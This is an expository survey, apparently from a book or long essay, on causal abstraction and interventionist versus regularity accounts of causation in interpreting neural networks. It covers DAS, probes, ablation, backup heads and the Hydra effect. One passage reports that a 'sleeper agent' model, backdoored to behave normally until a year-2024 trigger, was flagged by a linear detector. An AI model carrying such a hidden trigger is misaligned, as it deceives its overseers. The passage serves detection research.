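Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on Premack's task, which they call hierarchical equality. They trained a three-layer ReLU network instead of building one by hand. Each object was a random vector, and the network was also tested on vectors it had never seen, so it could not succeed by memorising objects. It solved the task perfectly.

They compared three algorithms that also solve the task. The first computes both relations, like the algorithm with B1 and B2. The second computes only the first pair's relation before the final step, and the third stores only the identity of the first object. The table gives the best IIA for the first layer of units. The brute-force search tried different groups of neighbouring units, and the last column uses the alignment with individual units that was closest to the learned rotation.

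| Variables in the algorithm | Learned rotation | Brute-force search | Closest units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First pair's relation | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The algorithm with both relations matched the network perfectly after a rotation, but a researcher who looked only at individual units would probably have rejected it. In the second layer, its best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was only 0.67, perhaps because the network had already begun to combine the two relations.

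Geiger, Wu and colleagues then tested whether the part of the layer that carried the first relation actually encoded the first object, with later layers computing the relation from it. They learned a second rotation to look for the object's identity within that part, but the IIA was at most 0.51. The network had apparently already computed the relation and did not keep the objects' identities in that part.

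These scores may be somewhat too high because they are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the rotation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks that answered at chance. No rotation raised the IIA in small networks, but the IIA did rise in networks whose layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The result for the trained network is convincing because its layers had only 16 or 32 units, but a high IIA in a very wide layer could partly reflect the larger space of rotations searched.

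### A relation or two words

A second experiment shows that even a perfect IIA can be misleading. The task was to decide whether one sentence entails another when they differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", since every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not entail "The people are not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm determines whether the first word entails the second, checks for negation, and reverses the result if it finds any.

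Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained the language model BERT to solve this task perfectly. DAS then found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, using 256 rotated directions for each of the two variables. But this time a second rotation split the entailment variable into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The layer had stored both words, and copying them also copies whether one entails the other. The perfect score therefore showed that the layer contained enough information to determine the relation, but not that the network had already computed it.

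### Language models that partly match

More recent work has applied DAS to a range of questions about language models:

- *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looks in several languages for a single direction that carries the link between a word such as "what" and the gap it fills later in the sentence.
- *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) examines how models keep using the right pronoun for a person.
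- *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests separate variables for the numbers and the units of measurement in comparisons of quantities, and concludes that both steer the model's decision.

A single algorithm often matches a language model only partly. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early, relatively simple language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They tested seven algorithms, each with one intermediate variable. The variable was a different one of the three numbers in each of the first three algorithms, the sum of a different pair in each of the next three, and the full sum in the last.

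DAS could locate each number separately up to the fourth of the model's twelve layers, but only the full sum by the eleventh. The layers in between partly matched several algorithms but fully matched none of the informative ones. Among the partial sums, X + Y fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right and has access to X but not Z when it reaches Y.

The algorithm with the full sum scored 100 per cent in every layer, but only because its intermediate variable is the answer itself, so it does not explain how the model adds. The variable is much like Franklin-Hall's, which includes every circumstance in which the pigeon pecks. Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure an explanation's strength as well as its IIA, where strength is the proportion of inputs that the explanation assigns to an algorithm other than this trivial one.

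To get stronger explanations, they combined algorithms. For each algorithm, their method looks for a large set of inputs on which the IIA reaches a chosen threshold. It keeps the algorithm with the largest set, removes those inputs and repeats the search with the rest. The trivial algorithm covers any remaining inputs. They also tried this on a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions made from "and", "or" and "not". With a required IIA of 100 per cent, the individual algorithms covered at most about half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75 and 88 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, every algorithm covered all the inputs, so combining them had no benefit.

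A combined explanation is more accurate, but the method selects inputs by how well an algorithm fits them, not by what they have in common. This resembles Schrenk's proposal to list a law's exceptions one by one. Knowing that the model adds X and Y first on a list of inputs does not explain why it does so on those inputs and not on others.

### How much a score establishes

IIA compares only outputs, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that it leaves out the algorithm's variables, its mechanisms and the causal links between them. According to *PLOT* (2026), a high IIA supports a correspondence on the tested pairs of inputs but does not establish an exact or constructive abstraction.

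*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter standard, a form of constructive abstraction in which each mechanism of the algorithm must have a counterpart in the network. The example network seems to meet this standard, since the functions for h1 and h2 implement the function for B1, and the functions for g1 to g4 and y implement the function for C. In a large model, finding such a correspondence would be much harder than getting a high score.

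IIA is also an estimate, because no one can test every pair of inputs to a language model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats this estimation as a statistical problem. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and with what probabilities. If the researcher then runs a fixed number n of independent tests, the true score is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured score with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 738 tests, and 1 point requires 18,445.

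This formula is not valid if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often the researcher checks. A version that adapts to how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than a simpler one.

Asiaee tried the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits, using simplified versions of the network as the high-level models rather than task-level algorithms. Each test copied randomly chosen internal values from the run on one image into the run on another. When each value had a 50 per cent chance of being copied, the best simplified model had an IIA of 69 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, the same model's IIA was 99 per cent, and 64 tests were enough to certify that it was at least 90 per cent. An IIA therefore means little unless one knows which interventions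 it covers.

The same method works for other scores based on interventions. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee certified after 357 tests that a circuit of 13 attention heads restored at least 95 per cent of a behaviour on average. Asiaee points out that certification shows only that the estimate is reliable, not that the score measures the right thing or that the proposed algorithm captures the network's causal structure.

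### Implementation and mechanism

Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to answer an older question in the philosophy of mind about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Early answers required only a mapping from physical states to computational states that preserves the order of steps. Critics objected that almost any system would then implement almost any computation. David Chalmers responded that the system's parts must also have the same causal structure as the computation's parts.

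Geiger, Harding and Icard make this response more precise. On their account, a system implements a computation if and only if the computation is an abstraction under translation of the system, relative to a suitable class of translations. The trained equality network implements the algorithm with B1 and B2 if the class includes rotations. If the class had no limits, nearly every network would implement nearly every algorithm. The account concerns relations between causal models, so applying it to a brain requires a causal model of the brain first.

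The account assumes that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, which some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny. Geiger, Harding and Icard do not defend this assumption. They think that a true claim about implementation is not always a good explanation, because a good explanation should also help to predict what a system does with new inputs.

Other authors make causation part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require its explanations to meet four conditions:

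- Model-level: they concern the network itself, not the larger software system around it.
- Ontic: they refer to things that really exist in the network, not just to useful fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: they follow the process from cause to effect, step by step and without gaps.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show them to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with statistical ones, in which X explains Y if and only if P(Y | X) differs from P(Y). By the statistical standard, exactly one of g3 and g4 being active would explain the answer "different relation", because it raises the probability of that answer from 0.5 to 1. Yet both units can only push the answer towards "same relation". They also exclude covering-law explanations, which appeal to general laws instead of a chain of events, such as deducing a model's loss from a scaling law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi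 use the definition to mark the boundaries of a field and accept that other kinds of interpretability can be useful, so it is not an argument against regularity accounts in general.

A regularity theorist can count the interchanges that researchers carry out as further runs of the network. Researchers could carry out all 256 for B1 in the example network, but most interchanges in a language model will never take place. The claim that the model would still match the algorithm under those interchanges is counterfactual, and an interventionist can take it literally.

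## Whether a unit that tracks a feature is a cause of behaviour

A unit can vary with a feature of the input on every run and still have no effect on the output. A regularity theorist must treat such a unit as a candidate cause until some run breaks the pattern, while an interventionist asks how the output would change if someone changed the unit. The difference matters in practice because it is usually easier to record what a unit responds to than to find out how it affects the output.

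### Selectivity and probes

Neuroscientists have long looked for cells that respond to one kind of stimulus, and researchers have borrowed the idea for networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a unit prefers one class of input:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. The index is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. The index can miss information because a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low score.

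Researchers use probes to find information that is spread over many units. A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations in one layer of a network. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a property such as positive or negative sentiment, it then compares the sum with a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. The probe's accuracy on new texts measures how well one can predict the property from that layer.

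High accuracy can reflect the power of the probe more than the content of the activations. Barez and colleagues describe the control task, a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers assign random labels to the inputs and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If a probe is 95 per cent accurate on parts of speech and 90 per cent accurate on random labels, most of its success could come from memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's "selectivity", which is distinct from the selectivity of a unit.

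Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. The probe may also have detected a different property that correlates with the intended one, as word frequency does with part of speech. A probe tests only the first of three requirements that Geiger and colleagues adopt for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can misrepresent the property.

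Correlation is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues discuss a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a prompt that gives the year as 2024. A simple linear detector ranked triggered inputs above untriggered ones more than 99 per cent of the time. Someone who only wants a warning can rely on such a detector as sailors rely on a barometer.

### What g3 does

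In the example network, g3 is 1 when the first pair is mismatched and 0 when it is alike, so a probe that read only g3 would be right on all sixteen inputs. The table compares g3 with two other units. The selectivity index treats the two answers as the classes, and the last three columns show how many answers change when someone fixes the unit at a value.

| Unit | Inputs on which it reveals whether the first pair is mismatched | Selectivity for the answer | Fixed at 0 | Fixed at its average | Fixed at 1 |
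|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 12 of 16 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| g1 | 12 of 16 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| g3 | 16 of 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Ablating g3 to zero never changes the answer. Since g3 has a negative weight, removing it can only raise the output's sum, which makes no difference when the answer is already "different relation". When both pairs are mismatched, g1 and g2 are 0, so the sum still cannot rise above zero.

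Activating g3 does change some answers. On the input (0,0,1,0), g2 and g4 are 1, so y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer is "different relation". Setting g3 to 1 makes the sum 1 − 0.99 − 0.99 = −0.98, so y is 0 and the answer becomes "same relation". Setting g3 to its average of 0.5 is enough to cause the same change.

A researcher who used only zero ablation would conclude that g3 does not matter, while one who used averages would conclude that it does. Calling one of the interventions unnatural cannot settle the disagreement, because both produce combinations that no ordinary input does. On ordinary inputs, g1 is never active without g3, and g2 is never active with it. Setting g3 to 0 on (1,0,0,0) breaks the first pattern, and setting it to 1 on (0,0,1,0) breaks the second.

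By Woodward's definition, a single intervention on g3 that changes the answer is enough to make g3 a cause of it, even though the zero ablation did not reveal this. This does not show that the network uses g3 to record whether the first pair is mismatched. The flip on (0,0,1,0) seems to support that idea, because "same relation" would be correct if the first pair were mismatched too. But on (0,0,0,0), setting g3 to 1 leaves the answer at "same relation", when a mismatch in the first pair should change it to "different relation". Reversing g3's usual value on each of the sixteen inputs changes four answers, whereas reversing B1 in the task-level algorithm would change all sixteen.

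The verdict on g3 thus depends on the kind of intervention as well as on the account of causation. If we judge by ordinary runs alone, its activity helps to cause the answer "different relation". If we judge by zero ablation, it has no effect on the answer. If we judge by the effect of activating it, it can cause the answer "same relation".

### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues tested whether more selective units matter more in three image-classifying networks. They held one unit at a time at zero and measured how much the network's performance fell. In the smallest network, which recognises handwritten digits, selectivity was almost unrelated to the drop in performance, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network that recognises everyday objects, the correlation was −0.428, so holding the more selective units at zero tended to reduce performance less. They concluded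 that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance.

The example network shows the same pattern on a small scale. h1 has the lowest possible selectivity for the answer and g1 has the highest, but setting either to zero changes four answers. Morcos and colleagues also found that fixing a unit at its average did more damage than fixing it at zero, and this holds for all three units in the table. Each of these units is 0 on at least half of the inputs and does not take its average value on any input. Mueller notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that researchers generally regard zero ablation as unprincipled except for units whose default value is 0.

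*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that the result of removing a unit depends on how one measures the damage. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms. A fall of 23 percentage points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points, so an average over all classes can hide almost all of a specialised unit's effect.

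Zhou and colleagues measured the largest drop in accuracy that removing a unit caused on any single class, and found that the drop was larger for more selective units. Removing the ten most important units for a class cut its accuracy by more than 40 per cent on average, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, because selectivity is a better predictor of which behaviour a unit affects than of the size of its overall effect.

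Both studies rely mostly on ablating single units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that this can mislead when other units carry the same information. Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective units, since it tests only fully trained networks.

### Selective neurons in language models

Recent studies of larger models usually ablate groups of neurons and compare the damage with the damage from ablating random groups. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. Ablating the neurons for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4 per cent and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. The models made grammatical errors but could still largely reason. After ablation of the neurons for physical reasoning, they wrote well-formed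 sentences but reached wrong conclusions. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested 25 cultural groups and found neurons whose removal mainly damaged answers about one culture.

Almost any ablation does some damage, so comparison with random units is important. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the top 1 per cent of units for various grammatical rules. Replacing their activations with an average lowered performance by 7.88 per cent, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82 per cent, so most of the damage did not depend on selecting units for grammar. Replacing activations with zero instead of the average made little difference in models whose average activations were close to zero. In GPT-2, where they often were not, the correlation between the damage from the two methods was only 0.541.

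### Directions for reading and directions for steering

A probe reads a feature from a direction in a model's activations, and steering adds a direction to those activations to change the model's output. If the model acted on truthfulness through the same direction that reveals it, the best direction for probing should also be the best for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the best directions for each, using truthfulness and sentiment, and found that they differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

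Suppose one unit carries a concept plus some noise, and a second unit carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, because this cancels the noise. But the mean difference between inputs with and without the concept lies entirely in the first unit. Steering along the probe's direction also changes the second unit, which the concept does not affect.

The distinction between reading and steering also applies to the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separated input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make the model produce particular words. Input features were mostly in early layers and output features in late ones, and the same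 feature was rarely effective in both roles. For example, one feature responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school" many times. A feature related to hair scored zero as an input feature, yet amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

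*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested the features behind a truthfulness probe by ablating them. Ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs. Ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent and mainly changed the probe's reading. Ablating random features flipped 1 per cent. An accurate probe can therefore rely both on features that cause the model's outputs and on features that only indicate them, and its weights alone do not distinguish the two.

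It would be a mistake to conclude that models generally ignore what probes can read. One way to test this is amnesic probing, which removes a probe's direction w from the activations h:

h_new = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing information from a model makes its behaviour worse, that information presumably mattered. But *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that removing one direction does not remove the information a probe read, because a new probe can often find it in another direction. Removing the whole set of relevant directions showed that the models in the study did depend on the readable information.

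The example network has this problem as well. For a probe that reads g3, amnesic probing sets g3 to 0. Another linear probe can still read from the same layer whether the first pair is mismatched, because g1 − g2 + g4 is 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. If that direction is removed too, no linear probe is always right, but all sixteen of the network's answers are still correct. By this layer, the network has already compared the pairs, and g1 + g2 holds the result. Removing information from a layer therefore tests whether the network still needs it there, but the network may have used it earlier.

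### Testing explanations of known systems

For most networks, no one knows the correct explanation, so it is hard to tell which tests to trust. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, therefore used ten systems whose explanations are already known, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a logic circuit, a small transformer and a microprocessor. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level explanation and one or more faulty ones, then tested more than thirty metrics to see whether each could tell the correct explanation from the faulty ones. Some metrics compare outputs, responses to changes in the input, or the results of interventions. Others, including probing accuracy, measure what information the system's internal states contain.

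Six further experiments contained faults that are hard or impossible to notice in ordinary runs. In one, an input x determines two quantities separately, m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2, so m tracks y perfectly but does not cause it. The faulty explanation is that m causes y, with y = 1.5m + 0.5. The two formulas for y agree for every x. For example, when x is 1, m is 3 and both give y = 5. But if someone sets m to 5 while x stays at 1, the faulty formula gives y = 8, while the actual value of y is still 5.

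In another experiment, the explanation is that X determines M, which determines Y, and that two other variables, a and b, are irrelevant. In the faulty case, Y is 1 if M is 1 or if a and b differ. Tests that change only X and M cannot detect this dependence on a and b, so it is necessary to intervene on the unmapped variables, which the explanation leaves out.

Only one family of metrics detected all six faults. These metrics measure the average difference between the explanation's predictions and the system's behaviour under randomly chosen interventions, including some on unmapped variables. Without the interventions on unmapped variables, they missed two faults. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the six. About 30 interventions were usually enough to tell a correct explanation from a faulty one, though errors that affect few inputs need proportionally more interventions.

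This is strong evidence that matching ordinary behaviour is not enough. The evidence for testing unmapped variables is narrower, since only two of the ten systems have any. In the other eight, Méloux and colleagues either assigned each low-level variable to the explanation or declared it internal. A researcher has to make this choice before applying the metric, and the example network shows that it can change the result. Nothing in the task-level algorithm corresponds to g3. If g3 counts as unmapped, the algorithm fails the test, because setting g3 to 1 can change the answer. If g3 counts as an internal step between the pairs and the answer, the test does not set it, and the algorithm passes.

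### The Donkey Kong transistor

Interventions can also identify real causes without producing much understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely, from its transistors to the instructions it carries out. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

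Jonas and Kording disabled each of the microprocessor's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and the remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others. Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a particular game happens to need. The result would probably not generalise to other games.

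Recording activity without intervening did no better. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. By the standards of neuroscience, they seemed tuned to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none of the five they examined was directly related to the pixel's brightness.

The disabled transistors meet Woodward's definition of a cause, since removing one changes whether the game starts. They are also INUS conditions in Mackie's sense, so a regularity theory does no better here. An interventionist can reply that causing an effect is only the minimum for explaining it. We can answer only one what-if question by disabling a transistor, but we can answer many from a description of the chip's adders and registers, including questions about games that no one has tried.

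Language models have similar parts. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identified a small number of "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. When neurons were removed at random from one eight-billion-parameter model, its scores on four benchmarks fell to zero only after almost 10 per cent of all neurons were removed. Keystone neurons are causes of the model's answers, but a part that every task needs explains little about how the model performs any one of them. The study of language and reasoning neurons is more informative because it tested each group on tasks other than the one used to find it.

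The microprocessor is also one of the ten systems in the benchmark of Méloux and colleagues, where the high-level explanations describe its logic gates and instructions. The two studies are compatible because interventions are a good way to check an explanation, even though disabling parts one at a time is a poor way to discover one. Jonas and Kording thought that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could propose it.

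### Intervened runs as further instances

A regularity theorist can accept all these experiments by counting the intervened runs among the instances of the pattern. For the second layer of the example network, this works well. Suppose the record contains all the ordinary runs and all the runs in which someone set g3 to 0. Applying Graßhoff and May's procedure to g1, g2, g3 and g4, the answer is "different relation" if and only if:

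g1 or g2 is active

g3 has dropped out, because "g3 and not g4" is now redundant. If the record also contains the runs with g3 set to 1, the condition becomes:

g1 is active, or g2 is active and g3 is not

The inactivity of g3 is now part of a sufficient condition for "different relation". This agrees with the interventionist's finding that activating g3 can only push the answer away from "different relation".

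Accepting this reply means conceding that the regularities in the network's ordinary behaviour do not determine which units are causes. It also means that some runs are more useful than others. Setting g3 to 1 only on inputs where it was already 1 would add to the record without changing the pattern. The useful runs are those that separate g3 from the units that usually accompany it, and interventions are designed to produce such runs. Baumgartner could accept this as a point about method, since a random fault that produced the same combinations would be just as useful.

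Regularity theorists and interventionists still disagree about interventions that never take place. In another experiment by Méloux and colleagues, an internal variable M can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the inputs only ever produce 0 or 2. According to one explanation, the output switches on when M is at least 2, and according to another, when M is at least 1. They differ only when M is 1. If nothing ever sets M to 1, every instance fits both explanations, and a regularity theorist has no grounds for calling either false. An interventionist can say that the second is false, because setting M to 1 would leave the output off. The difference has no consequences while the inputs stay the same, but it could matter if a new kind of input made M equal to 1.

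## Redundant and backup parts in circuits

Regularity theorists claim an advantage over counterfactual theories when an effect has more causes than it needs. Such cases matter for neural networks because researchers often test a component's role by removing it, and removing one cause may not change the effect if another is enough to produce it.

### Two stones and a bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a glass bottle. The stones hit it at the same moment and shatter it, though either alone would have been enough. This is called overdetermination, which means that several causes occur together and each is enough for the effect. If either person had not thrown, the other's stone would still have shattered the bottle. So if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw was a cause.

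A regularity account avoids this result. Each throw belongs to a sufficient condition for the shattering, and both conditions were present. Mackie hesitated over such cases, but on Baumgartner's theory both throws are causes.

The example network's answer is overdetermined on the slightly altered input (1,0,0.9,0), where g1 is 0.1, g3 is 1 and g4 is 0.9. Either g3 or g4 alone is enough to push the output's sum below zero and keep the answer at "same relation".

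| Change on (1,0,0.9,0) | Sum before the last ReLU | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.781 | same relation |
| g3 set to 0 | −0.791 | same relation |
| g4 set to 0 | −0.89 | same relation |
| Both set to 0 | 0.1 | different relation |

A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither g3 nor g4 mattered here.

Preemption is harder for both accounts. Suppose Suzy's stone arrives first, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle used to be. Only Suzy's throw caused the shattering, but the bottle would still have shattered without it. The simple regularity "the bottle shatters if and only if Suzy or Billy throws" treats the two throws alike, so it cannot single out Suzy's as the cause.

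Baumgartner's solution is to add the intermediate steps:

- Suzy's stone hits the bottle if and only if Suzy throws.
- Billy's stone hits the bottle if and only if Billy throws and Suzy's stone does not hit it.
- The bottle shatters if and only if one of the stones hits it.

A cause must then lie on an active causal route to its effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a route is roughly a chain in which each factor belongs to a minimally sufficient condition of the next, and the rest of that condition is present. The route from Suzy's throw is active, but the route from Billy's throw breaks at the first step because Suzy's stone hit the bottle. Because Baumgartner also requires permanence, Billy's throw is not a cause even if it looked like one before the intermediate steps were included. Michael Strevens has argued that Mackie's original theory could already handle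 preemption. As with other small cases, though, Baumgartner's verdict depends on assuming that the three regularities are complete.

### Changing several things at once

Interventionists can also deal with the stones, but they have to do more than change one variable and let everything else respond. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) sets out a definition by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that also lets them hold any of the other variables at their actual values, and change several variables together if no smaller group of them would change the effect.

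In preemption, Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and stop Suzy from throwing, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. Stopping Billy never saves the bottle, whatever we hold fixed. In overdetermination, we have to stop both throws to save the bottle, so each throw is part of a cause.

Setting h1 to 200 on (1,0,1,0) creates preemption in the example network. The answer is then "different relation", with g1 = 199 and y = 0.01. Setting h1 to 0 instead turns g1 off but lets g2 rise from 0 to 1, and y is again 0.01. If we also hold g2 at its actual value of 0, the sum is −0.99 and the answer becomes "same relation". Zero ablation alone would miss h1's role, although setting h1 to 1 would reveal it.

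Under Halpern's definition, whether one person's act counts as a cause can, oddly, depend on what another person could have done instead. Dyrkolbotn illustrates this with a poisoning. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a full one, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her dose alone would have saved him, so Jane's dose is not a cause. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, both doses have to change to save him, so Jane's is part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn finds a similar problem in Wright's legal test, which resembles Mackie's theory, so regularity theorists do not clearly have an advantage. In a neural network, whether a component counts as a cause can likewise depend on which values researchers are willing to give other components.

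### Dependence along a chain

Mueller uses another example to warn against inferring causes from chains of dependence. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive, as McDermott's case of the dog bite also showed. The network with h1 at 200 has the same structure. Its answer depends on g1, and g1 depends on h1, but setting h1 to 0 leaves the answer unchanged.

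Halpern has given conditions under which C depends on A if B depends on A and C depends on B. One set requires that A can bring about every value of B and that every path from A to C goes through B. Mueller expects single neurons or attention heads to meet these conditions rarely, because many components influence each later one and information can usually take another path.

This makes it hard to decide which components belong in a circuit. If every component must affect the output, the circuit may leave out the parts that explain how an important intermediate component arises. But if a component only has to affect some later component, the circuit may become too large to understand.

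Mueller illustrates the first problem with Pythia-70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list from 3 to 4. Samuel Marks and colleagues had found that the model combines two mechanisms, one that copies earlier list elements and one that promotes the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism relied on a "succession" feature in layer 3, but nothing in the circuit fed into this feature, so it was unclear how the model computed it.

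Mueller repeated the search, this time looking for causes of the succession feature's activation instead of the model's output. This revealed a chain of earlier features that responded first to particular numbers, then to sequences of numbers in any order, and then to increasing sequences. Another chain led from commas in general to commas within lists of numbers. The search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts used more than how the model counts. Mueller therefore recommends keeping some local dependencies but testing them on more varied data.

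### The indirect object circuit

The best-known backup parts are in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how this model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and the model gave it a higher probability than "John" in 99.3 per cent of such sentences.

Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. Its main steps are:

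1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to keep later heads from attending to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

To remove a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with the average of its outputs on similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This kept information about grammar but removed information about which name was repeated. When they removed the three name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying.

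Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the backups work using the margin between the model's score for the correct name and its score for the other name. Removing all three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

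Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the backups at the outputs they have in the intact model. The model lost a further 0.57 of its margin. The method uses the same idea as Halpern's treatment of the stones, since it prevents the backups from doing anything they did not actually do.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found backup behaviour in a larger model and on a different task. Their model had 7 billion parameters and completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a certain player was known for. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

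Another part of the recovery came from some late layers that normally lower the score of the most likely answer. They lowered it less once an earlier layer had stopped promoting that answer. At the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the removed contribution and the compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance.

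Wang and colleagues suggested that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they found backups in a model trained without dropout. They speculated that training might occasionally break components, which would make backups useful.

They also gave a simple model of why an ablation with no effect is hard to interpret. Let u be the input, let x = u, and let the output be y = x + f, where f is the response of a later component. There are two ways in which setting x to 0 could leave y unchanged:

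- Self-repair: f is 0 as long as x = u, but becomes u if x changes. The output is always u.
- Erasure: f is always −x. The output is always 0.

In self-repair, x produces the output in the intact model and f is a backup, whereas in erasure, f cancels whatever x contributes. Ablating x has the same result in both cases, so telling them apart also requires looking at what f does before the ablation.

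Later studies found similar effects in other models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, measured the effect of removing single heads from Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but removing them still had a small effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found compensation in a vision model. It compared ablation with random changes of the same size and found that the compensation depended on what the removed part computed, not just on how much the ablation disturbed the model.

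### Whether the backups were inactive

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like self-repair does not work the way the term "preemption" suggests, with a backup that does nothing until the main component fails, like Billy's stone. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two "core" neurons in each carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

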